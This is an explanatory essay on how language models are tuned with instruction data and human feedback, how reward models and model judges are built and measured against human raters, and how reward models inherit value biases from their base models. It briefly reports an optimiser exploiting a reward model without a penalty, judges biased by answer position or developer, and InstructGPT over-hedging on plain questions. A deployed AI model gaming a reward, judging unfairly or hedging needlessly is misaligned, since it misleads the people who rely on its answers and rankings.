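# Instruction tuning, human feedback and whether language models learn to judge as people do

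## How language models are tuned, and three ways to get a ranking from them

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people like. This further training produces chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers now also often use language models to judge which of two answers is better, a job that paid human raters used to do. These judgments help determine which system ranks first in a comparison and which answers the next model learns from.

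The first use might prepare models for the second, because much of the further training draws on records of what people prefer. Whether the trained models judge answers roughly as people do depends on what the training changes and on how one gets a judgement from them.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A base model has learned only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued much like a web page, with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

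Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, produces much of that difference in form. Developers collect instructions paired with good answers and continue training the model on them with the same objective as before, raising the probability of each successive token. Special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Only the answer's tokens count towards the objective, so the model learns to write replies rather than users' questions. The number of examples has grown from around 10,000 in the recipe for InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later ones, to around a million, mostly machine-written, in Tülu 3's 2024 recipe. Each example contains one answer to copy, with no slightly worse answer for comparison.

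A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A labeller reads both and records which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, though Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie. Training usually keeps only which answer won and discards how strongly the labeller preferred it. Lambert points out that a pair can be useful even when both answers are wrong. The choices also reflect labellers' habits, such as a liking for long answers and flattery. The preferences do not always come from people. In many recent datasets, a strong language model picks the winner. The makers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, did not compare answers at all. They took an answer from a large Qwen 3 model as the better one and an answer from a very small Qwen 3 model as the worse one.

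Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, begins by building a reward model from these pairs. Developers usually start from the instruction-tuned model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number, the answer's score. To train that number they need a link between scores and choices, and the usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, the chance that A beats B is the logistic function of the difference:

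P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the chance that A wins is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores would give 50%. Scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because the chance depends only on the difference, so a single answer's score means nothing by itself.

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the labeller chose. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so choices the model rated less probable change its weights more. Giving each answer a single score also assumes that people's preferences fit one common scale. Under Bradley–Terry, if A usually beats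 B and B usually beats C, then A must usually beat C, and disagreement between two labellers with opposite tastes is treated as noise.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chat model's weights so that the tokens of well-scored answers become more probable. A penalty grows as the chat model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The reward model only approximates people's opinions, and without the penalty, the algorithm will find text that scores highly but reads badly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, widening the gap in probability between the two relative to the reference model.

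Developers no longer use either method alone. Post-training, which means all training after the base model, now includes a growing share of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. In several recent recipes, developers train specialist models separately and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Lambert counts nine such specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. It is hard to tell from outside which stage made such a model judge well or badly.

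### Three read-outs

A researcher can rank two answers with a language model by comparing the scores a reward model gives them, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to them, or asking a chat model which is better.

The reward model's score is the simplest to use. One feeds in the prompt with each answer and compares the two scores. But somebody must first have trained the reward model, and its scores are predictions of which answer one particular group of labellers would have chosen.

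A likelihood score needs no special training, and a base model yields one as readily as a tuned model does. Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, give the definition on which it rests. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the prompt and the tokens before it:

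P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The evaluator ranks the more probable answer higher. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so longer answers tend to rank lower. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each have a combined probability of about one in a thousand, and twenty such tokens about one in a million. A common remedy is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities, which can reverse the ranking. Either way, the score measures how readily the model would write the answer itself, so it reflects quality only to the extent that good answers are also likely ones.

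A prompted judge is a chat model asked in words which answer is better or what score an answer deserves. A widely copied prompt from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat test, asks the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and a few other qualities, explain its choice briefly, and finish with a verdict for A, B or a tie. Some researchers skip the written verdict and compute the rating from the model's probabilities. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and averaged the five digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. This is still a prompted judge because it uses the probability of each rating, not the probability of the answer being judged.

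The MT-Bench prompt also warns the model against two common faults. Position bias means favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and length bias means favouring the longer answer whatever it contains. Warnings do not remove position bias, but swapping the answers exposes it. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 pairs of answers in both orders. The pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous systems. Verdicts were consistent across the two orders on 79% to 89% of the pairs, depending on the judge. Chance variation between runs explains some of the inconsistent verdicts, though probably not those of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. When Han and Kim repeated 500 of the pairs, its combined verdict over the two orders never changed, yet swapping the answers altered its choice on about 14%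 of pairs.

A tuned model can rank answers well by one read-out and badly by another, mainly because RLHF trains it to write answers rather than judge them. During reinforcement learning, the chat model writes answers and receives a score for each, but it never compares two answers or defends a choice. The reward model, a separate set of weights that users don't talk to, does the comparing. If the chat model also judges well when asked, the ability may come from what the base model knew, from instruction tuning on similar tasks, or as a side effect of learning to write better. Some developers train models specifically to judge, but the standard recipe doesn't include this step.

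Suppose there are two answers to a question about how to sleep better. One is a plain sentence about regular hours, caffeine and a dark room, and the other is a long plan with headings and bullet points. A chat model that has learned to write such plans will probably assign the sentence a low probability. But if asked which answer would suit a reader in a hurry, the same model may well pick the sentence. The likelihood score and the verdict can disagree because they measure different things. Any base model gives a likelihood score, but when asked for a verdict it may only produce more text of the same sort, much as it may follow a question about the capital of France with one about the capital of Germany.

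Lambert reports that prompted judges tend to trail trained reward models on benchmarks made for testing reward models. So a claim that tuning improved or spoiled a model's judgement is incomplete without the method used to get the ranking.

### Agreement on pairs and agreement on systems

The simplest measure of an evaluator is agreement, the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as a person. Two raters who choose at random will agree on half of all pairs on average, and an evaluator that follows a fixed rule can do better without reading the answers. For example, if people pick the newer of two systems on 70% of pairs, an evaluator that always picks the newer system will agree with them 70% of the time.

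Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall proportions but chose independently. For the evaluator that always names the newer system, p_e is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, the same as p_o, so kappa is 0. Kappa ranges from −1 for perfect disagreement to 1 for perfect agreement, with 0 for chance agreement. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the customary reading, in which values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

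Correcting for chance agreement can substantially change how judges compare. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared language-model judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and about 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

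Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) used kappa in an early version of *Judging the Judges* and then replaced it with an older measure, Scott's pi. They objected that kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own proportions, so it does not penalize an evaluator for having different proportions from people, even though that difference is part of what one wants to detect. Scott's pi pools the two sets of proportions before calculating chance agreement. On that measure, the evaluator that always names the newer system scores about −0.18 rather than 0.

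These measures all concern single pairs. Often the practical question is which of several whole systems is best, and then the thing to compare is two rankings, one from adding up the evaluator's verdicts and one from adding up people's. Spearman's correlation does this. Take the difference d between each system's place in the two rankings, square the differences and add them up. For n systems without ties,

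ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are four systems and the evaluator swaps the top two, the squared differences in rank add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.8.

An evaluator can do poorly on pairs of answers and still rank systems well, because mistakes that fall evenly on all systems cancel when the verdicts are added up. An evaluator that is uniformly too strict or too lenient, for example, will mark many answers wrongly but still put the systems in the right order. Thakur and colleagues had thirteen judges mark trivia answers from nine models. Mistral 7B's agreement with the human markers, measured by Scott's pi, was only 0.66, and a crude check for whether the reference answer appears in the response reached 0.64. Yet their rankings of the nine models correlated with the human ranking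 at 0.98 and 0.99. Llama-3 70B was the best judge on single answers, with a pi of 0.88, but its ranking correlated less closely with the human one, at 0.93.

But a judge's mistakes may not be spread evenly across systems. In Han and Kim's Chatbot Arena comparison, every judge had a low kappa with the users' votes, from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because the sample kept only votes for one side, so any tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. The judges' rankings of nine systems varied far more. The Spearman correlation with the users' ranking was 0.97 for both Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.78 for Claude Opus 5.5, and only 0.22 for GPT-6 Luna. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems much more than the users did, and collecting more verdicts with that bias would only make the wrong ranking more certain. However, with only nine systems, random mistakes at the same rate could have produced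 any of these rankings, and the bias showed only when the results were broken down by developer.

The best evaluator for judging single answers may not be the best for ranking whole systems. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) used human judgements from one dataset, AlpacaFarm, to rank evaluators twice, first by their agreement with those judgements on single answers and then by how well they ranked whole systems. The two rankings differed substantially.

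### What the human baseline can and cannot show

People disagree about which answer is better, so no evaluator can agree with all of them, and 75% agreement may be excellent or mediocre depending on the pairs of answers. Evaluators are usually measured against the human baseline, which is how often people agree with one another on the same pairs. An evaluator can beat this baseline without judging better than a person, as some arithmetic shows.

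If 80% of raters prefer the more popular answer in every pair, two raters drawn at random both choose it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both choose the other answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. An evaluator that always picks the more popular answer agrees with a random rater 80% of the time, twelve points above the human baseline. It can exceed that baseline without detecting anything the raters missed, because it never picks the less popular answer, whereas a random rater does so on a fifth of the pairs. Even an evaluator that picks the less popular answer on a tenth of the pairs agrees with a random rater 74% of the time.

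The 80% is also the maximum, since no evaluator can agree with a randomly chosen rater more often than the majority's answer does. On real questions the maximum can be lower. In *Predicting ConceptNet Path Quality Using Crowdsourced Assessments of Naturalness* (2019), 16 people answered each of 59 questions about which of two chains of linked concepts was more natural. Always predicting the majority choice would have scored 70.1%.

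In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), human annotators and two model judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, compared research ideas and could call a tie. The judges matched the annotators exactly 64% and 65% of the time, while the annotators matched one another only 44% of the time. Most of this apparent advantage comes from ties. If only opposite preferences count as disagreement, the annotators agreed with one another on 90% of comparisons and the judges agreed with the annotators on 90% and 93%, so the judges' lead shrinks from about twenty points to three at most.

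A single average can also hide mistakes on the easy pairs. Suppose raters are unanimous on half of the pairs and split 60 to 40 on the rest. Two raters then agree 76% of the time. An evaluator that sides with the majority on every contested pair but gets one in twenty of the unanimous pairs wrong scores 77.5%, which is above the human baseline even though it makes mistakes that no rater made.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found much the same pattern in real labels. In one of their datasets, MNLI, five people judge whether one sentence follows from another. On Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, the labels of Claude 3 Sonnet matched the human majority at 0.72, and people matched one another at 0.70. This overall parity came from the disputed items. On the 58% of items where all five people gave the same label, human agreement was perfect and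 the model reached only 0.83. On the most disputed 16%, people scored 0.04 against one another and the model scored 0.37. When two people disagree on an item, even a random label can't agree with them less than they agree with each other. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for items on which people agree and items on which they disagree.

The figures of 68% and 80% would be the same whether the majority were right on every pair or wrong on every pair, so they do not show how often an evaluator that follows the majority is right. Agreement between raters does limit how accurate the raters can be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the average rater's accuracy cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement over all pairings of raters, including each rater's perfect agreement with themselves. The proof assumes that one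 rater being right does not make another less likely to be right. For a large panel with 68% agreement, the limit is about 82%. Showing that an evaluator is more accurate than people would also require a lower limit on the evaluator's accuracy, which cannot be derived from its agreement with the votes without a further assumption about how its mistakes relate to the raters' mistakes. On matters of taste there may be no correct answer, and a high score can show at most that the evaluator predicts a typical person's choices better than another person would.

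A model's agreement with people also depends on which people it is compared with. Narayanan used 1,600 summaries that had been rated by both a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers. The ratings of one judge model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, correlated at 0.55 with the experts' average and at 0.04 with the crowdworkers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Each crowdworker correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of their panel, so they were not answering at random, but the experts' average predicted their ratings no better than the judge did. From the smallest judge, with half a billion parameters, to the largest, with 32 billion, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed near zero. The experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores, whereas the crowdworkers rated in one round, so it is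 unclear whether expertise or procedure caused the panels to differ.

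## InstructGPT's reward model and the labellers it learned from

In early 2022, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 often failed to do what a user asked. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which began the story when given the same request. In the process, they trained a reward model on people's rankings of answers and reported how often its scores agreed with people's choices.

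### The labellers and their instructions

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. The researchers checked how closely candidates agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cut-off of 75% agreement on both. They also graded candidates' own replies to delicate requests, and asked candidates which cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech for. Candidates whose taste in answers differed much from the researchers' were therefore unlikely to be hired. Of the 19 labellers who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Three-quarters were under 35, and about nine in ten had a degree.

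The labellers worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers about hard cases in a shared chat room. When they labelled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations of InstructGPT, OpenAI reversed that order. So the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one people later used to judge the finished system.

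The training set for the reward model had 33,207 prompts. Customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website wrote about 80% of them, and labellers wrote the rest. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing, such as a story or an advertisement. The labellers had to guess what each customer wanted and couldn't see where the answer would be used.

### Turning rankings into a score

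For each prompt, a labeller saw four to nine answers. The labeller rated each one from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (whether it gave harmful advice, for example), and then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. Any two answers make a preference pair, so K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. The whole set of prompts could yield about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI dropped the ties.

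Ranking let OpenAI collect comparisons faster, but the pairs from one ranking can never form a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. OpenAI also usually paid only one labeller to judge each comparison, so the data rarely recorded disagreement between labellers. For both reasons, the labels may fit a single scale of quality better than people's preferences do.

The loss is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over all the pairs from a prompt:

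loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × Σ ln σ(r_w − r_l)

σ is the logistic function, r_w is the score of the answer that the labeller ranked higher, and r_l is the score of the other answer. Suppose a labeller ranks four answers A, B, C, D, and the reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and 0.5. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, and each adds between 0.13 and 0.47 to the total loss. The model wrongly scores D above C, and that pair adds 0.97. The average loss is 0.40, and two-fifths of it comes from that one mistake. Dividing by the number of pairs gives a prompt with nine answers the same weight as a prompt with four.

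Ouyang and colleagues first tried shuffling all the pairs together, but the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. An answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on it up to eight separate times. Training on all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this and took less computation, because the model had to process each answer only once.

The reward model had 6 billion parameters. A version with 175 billion could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable. The final reward model started from a GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on public language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from one tuned on the labellers' own example answers. They give no figures, but the similarity suggests that instruction tuning added little to the reward model's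 judgement, and that most of it came from the base model and the rankings.

### How closely the scores followed the labellers

The paper gives four figures that are easy to mix up.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Training labellers with one another | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Separately hired labellers with one another | 77.3% ± 1.3 |
| Reward models with labellers they had learned from | 72.4% ± 0.4 |
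| Reward models with labellers left out of their training | 69.6% ± 0.9 |

The last two figures come from an experiment with the original team of labellers. OpenAI split them into five groups, trained a reward model on data from four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each group was used for testing once. The 77.3% comes from a second set of labellers, whom OpenAI hired from the same vendors without a screening test and who produced no training data. Ouyang and colleagues report no reward-model accuracy for this second set, so the difference between 69.6% and 77.3% doesn't establish an eight-point shortfall.

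The fair comparison is between the reward model's 72.4% agreement with labellers and the labellers' 72.6% agreement with each other. These are about equal, but an evaluator that always picked the more popular answer could score higher than 72.6%, depending on how the labellers' disagreements were spread across pairs. If every pair split the labellers in the same proportion, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 84% of them preferred the popular answer, so this evaluator would score 84%. If the labellers were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, no evaluator could do better than 72.6%. The reward model was therefore between zero and eleven points below the best possible score. This range assumes that both figures describe similar pairs, but most comparisons had only one labeller, so the agreement between labellers must come from a smaller set that several people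 labelled.

The reward models' accuracy fell only slightly, from 72.4% to 69.6%, on labellers whose choices they had never seen. It would have fallen much further if they had mostly learned the quirks of individual contractors, so what they learned was largely common to the team.

However, the labellers could share preferences for reasons that have little to do with what people in general prefer. All five groups had passed a test of agreement with OpenAI's researchers, read the same instructions and asked their questions in the same chat room. A preference that came from the instructions would easily pass the held-out test. InstructGPT's over-hedging may be an example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it over-hedges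 partly because they had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and the reward model learned this preference.

The separately hired labellers are a somewhat harder test, since nobody had screened them for agreement with the researchers. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the training labellers did. But this result is evidence about the chat model, on a contrast that was easy to see. It doesn't show whether the reward model could predict these labellers' choices between two fairly good answers, or the choices of the customers who wrote the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this, describing the result as alignment to a particular set of labellers, who were influenced by their instructions and by being paid for the work.

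### The judge and the writer

OpenAI trained a reward model to judge answers, then used reinforcement learning to train chat models to write answers it scored highly. The reinforcement learning ran for 256,000 episodes, each with one answer to one prompt, without any human labelling. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of all the chat models, including one with 175 billion parameters.

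This worked well as training in writing. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. But the labellers' rankings reached the chat models only as scores. A few customers' prompts did call for something like a verdict. Requests for classification made up 3.5% of the prompts, and one of the paper's illustrative examples is a request to rate how sarcastic a text is, from 1 to 10. This gave the models little practice at deciding which of two long answers a person would prefer, so InstructGPT's success at writing is weak evidence that it could judge.

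By 2022, OpenAI was also using the reward model as an evaluator. During instruction tuning, the researchers tracked the probability that the model being tuned assigned to human-written answers it had not trained on. This probability began to fall after one pass through the examples, but the reward model's scores and people's ratings kept improving with further passes. The researchers trained for 16 passes and chose the final version by its reward score, which they found predicted human preferences better than the probability did.

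### From rankings to millions of pairs

Reward models are still trained with nearly the same loss as they were then, but their training data have changed. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of open reward models with the plain Bradley–Terry loss. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers that language models had written.

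People and models divided the labelling. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, fewer than 20 annotators checked part of the data by hand. They could search the web, consult chat models and have code run, but had to make the final decision themselves. Liu and colleagues put the number of fully checked pairs at under 500,000. At the team's stated pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, about nine months of work would produce roughly 100,000 labels.

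Chat models labelled the other pairs in this stage. For each pair, the researchers added to the prompt similar pairs that people had already labelled, then combined the labels from several models. They repeated the process eight times. After each round, they tested a reward model on the human labels and fetched new pairs similar to those it was tested on, with more for the pairs it got wrong or was less confident about. They fetched eight for each pair it got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and one for each it got right with 90% confidence.

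The second stage screened the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human involvement. Two reward models from the first stage, one of them trained only on human-checked labels, did most of the screening, and chat models assessed labels that looked doubtful. Liu and colleagues then had a sample checked by people, who agreed with 86% of the labels the two reward models had kept and 92% of those they had reversed.

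The clearest test against human choices is PPE Preference, a set of 16,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. All the results below come from Liu and colleagues.

| Training data | Votes predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork 8B model, 80,000 pairs | 62.2% |
| Popular open datasets combined, uncleaned | 65.5% |
| 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes, uncleaned | 69.4% |
| New Skywork 8B model, 26 million cleaned pairs | 77.3% |
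| The same, plus discarded pairs with their labels reversed | 79.8% |

According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the earlier model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The new one did too, so the gain of 15 points came mainly from the data, through a mixture of more pairs and cleaner labels. A model trained on the uncleaned open datasets scored 65.5%, about twelve points below one trained on the cleaned set, which gives a rough idea of how much the cleaning contributed. However, Liu and colleagues do not name the starting model for that run, and the choice affects the score. A Qwen3 model of the same size scored only 70.6% when trained on the same 26 million pairs.

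A cleaner experiment used an earlier version of the data, but its results are available only as averages across several benchmarks, many of which test whether an answer is correct. After eight rounds, training on the original labels gave an average of 72.2, filtering raised it to 79.0, and adding the reversed pairs raised it to 83.0. When chat models and a reward model did the filtering without any human examples, the average was 74.2. Human labels therefore mattered a great deal, even though they were a small share of the total. The gain on human votes alone could be larger or smaller than the gain in these averages.

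The value of human labels also depended on what help the annotators had. In a single round of labelling, labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, much as Chatbot Arena voters do, raised the average benchmark score by only 0.4 points. Giving annotators a description of what a good answer to that prompt should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them also use search and chat models increased it to 3.2.

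Dataset size mattered less than one might expect. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a human-annotated dataset of just over 40,000 samples, predicted 65.5% of the Chatbot Arena votes, as many as all the uncleaned datasets combined. The 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena itself did better than either, but gave one of the lower averages across all the benchmarks. As with InstructGPT, a reward model best predicts the preferences of the kind of people who labelled its data, and doing well with one group doesn't guarantee doing well with another.

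The finished reward model also predicted people's preferences slightly better than the chat models that had helped with the labelling. Liu and colleagues combined those models' judgements and tested them as a single judge, which predicted 75.7% of the Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 77.3% for the reward model. On pairs with a checkable right answer, the combined judge did better, by 89.6% to 83.4%. Training on millions of comparisons seems to have helped the reward model more with predicting what people like than with identifying correct answers.

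### Errors and differences of taste

Cleaning assumes that a label can be wrong, which is reasonable for a question about a date or a piece of code but much less clear for other pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, an earlier human-labelled dataset, are noise, compared with 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early dataset, and 48% in SHP, another large human-labelled set. Many of the flagged pairs are probably close calls, or choices by people who wanted something different, because a dataset with 48% of its labels mistaken would be little better than coin tosses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) objects more generally that disagreement often reflects ambiguity or differing values, and that pooling the labels determines which of those values the model can learn.

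Skywork's procedure probably removes some of these differences along with the errors. Annotators prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, discarded those they could not decide, and followed written criteria for each prompt instead of their own preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that minority preferences may get lost. They avoided conflicting pairs because, in early trials, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make the reward models fall back on superficial cues such as formatting.

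It is hard to tell from Chatbot Arena votes how much of the remaining error is due to taste. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists the human labels in PPE as coming from a single person each, so nobody knows how often a second voter would have agreed. A score of 77.3% might be close to the highest achievable score or well below it. We also can't measure progress by comparing it with InstructGPT's 72.4%, because the people, prompts and answers were all different.

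Other reward models still do much worse. *DualEval* (2026) tested a public and a proprietary reward model on 891 pairs of responses in which people clearly preferred one. Overall, the proprietary model picked the preferred response 75% of the time and the public model 62%. On coding prompts, the public model's figure was only 57%.

*WildReward* (2026) trained a reward model on the feedback in users' ordinary conversations with chat models instead of annotated pairs, with results comparable to or better than those of conventional reward models. This replaces hired labellers with users, which OpenAI's held-out test could not do. But the model still gives an answer the same score for every user.

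Other researchers try to preserve the disagreement between labellers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets in which several people labelled each pair, and trains the reward model to predict a spread as well as an average score. *TIGER* (2026) had two researchers with PhDs each rate 2,000 research ideas, and trained a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings. It also trained reward models on ratings by language models. For every rater, human or machine, the model trained on that rater's own judgements predicted them best. The accuracy of InstructGPT's reward models fell by only about three percentage points on labellers whose judgements were not in the training data, but those labellers had all followed the same instructions.

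## Reward models trained on the same choices from different base models

A reward model learns from people's choices, but its training starts from a language model that already has tendencies. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines how far those tendencies persist in the reward model. It compares reward models built on Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, with ones built on Llama 3, Meta's family. If the family makes a difference, the recorded choices alone do not determine a reward model's scores.

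### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, an earlier paper by several of the same researchers (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and use the reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. They then sort the tokens by score. Because the ranking is complete, it doesn't depend on which answers a researcher thought to try. The answers must be very short, though, because Llama 3's vocabulary already allows about 16 billion two-token answers.

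In 2025, Christian and colleagues found that two reward models from the same developer favored different words. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and the rare word "sonder". The one built on Llama ranked "freedom" first. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", probably because these words appear disproportionately in the rejected answers of preference datasets. So some of these results come from the preference data, and some may come from the starting model.

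Across the ten reward models in that paper, base model family alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how similarly two models ranked the tokens. But reward models with similar places on RewardBench, a public leaderboard, also ranked tokens similarly. In a regression with both factors, leaderboard place had nearly all the explanatory power, and family's separate contribution was small and statistically uncertain.

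### Ten published reward models

For the 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues used measurements instead of impressions. They again took ten leading reward models from RewardBench, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. The prompts varied in the adjective, the phrase after it ("ever", "in the world", "of all time") and the request for a single word.

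The researchers used two word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated, rather than picking out revealing words by eye. The Big Two dictionary contains words of agency, which concern a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and words of communion, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). The Moral Foundations Dictionary covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Each reward model ranked 263 words from the first list and 2,040 from the second for every prompt.

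On the positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The families' averages differed by about four-tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random draw from the family with the higher average would beat a random draw from the other about 61% of the time, which is a clear tendency with a lot of overlap. The ten highest-scoring tokens for the Gemma-based models included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. Communion words also outnumbered agency words in the Llama-based models' top ten, but by a smaller margin, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33.

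The prompts about the worst thing help check whether a reward model scores some words highly whatever the question. This was a plausible concern, because in 2025 Christian and colleagues had found that many reward models give common words higher scores. Such a bias would raise the same words on both kinds of prompt. But when asked for the worst thing, the models reversed their pattern for agency and communion words. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. Among the moral words, only care words clearly reversed. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher on both kinds of prompt, and Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both, so those differences may have little to do with values.

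However, comparing ten published models can't isolate the effect of the base model family, because their developers used different data and methods. The models also differed in size. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### The same difference before any reward training

If reward models inherit the difference, the models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 agency and communion nouns by their likelihood scores in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. On positive prompts, Llama ranked the agency words higher and Gemma ranked the communion words higher. The pattern reversed on negative prompts. The base models gave the same result, so the difference existed before instruction tuning.

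The researchers also turned the gap between the two models into a reward of its own. RLHF with a penalty for straying from the reference model has a known ideal outcome. It multiplies the probability of each answer y to a prompt x by a factor that grows with the answer's reward r:

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

π₁ is the model before training, π₂ is the model afterwards, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

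r(x, y) = β × ln(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. DPO relies on the same formula. For almost any two models, even if the second wasn't trained from the first, the formula gives the reward that would have turned the first into the second. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the highest-scoring words are those with the largest ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's.

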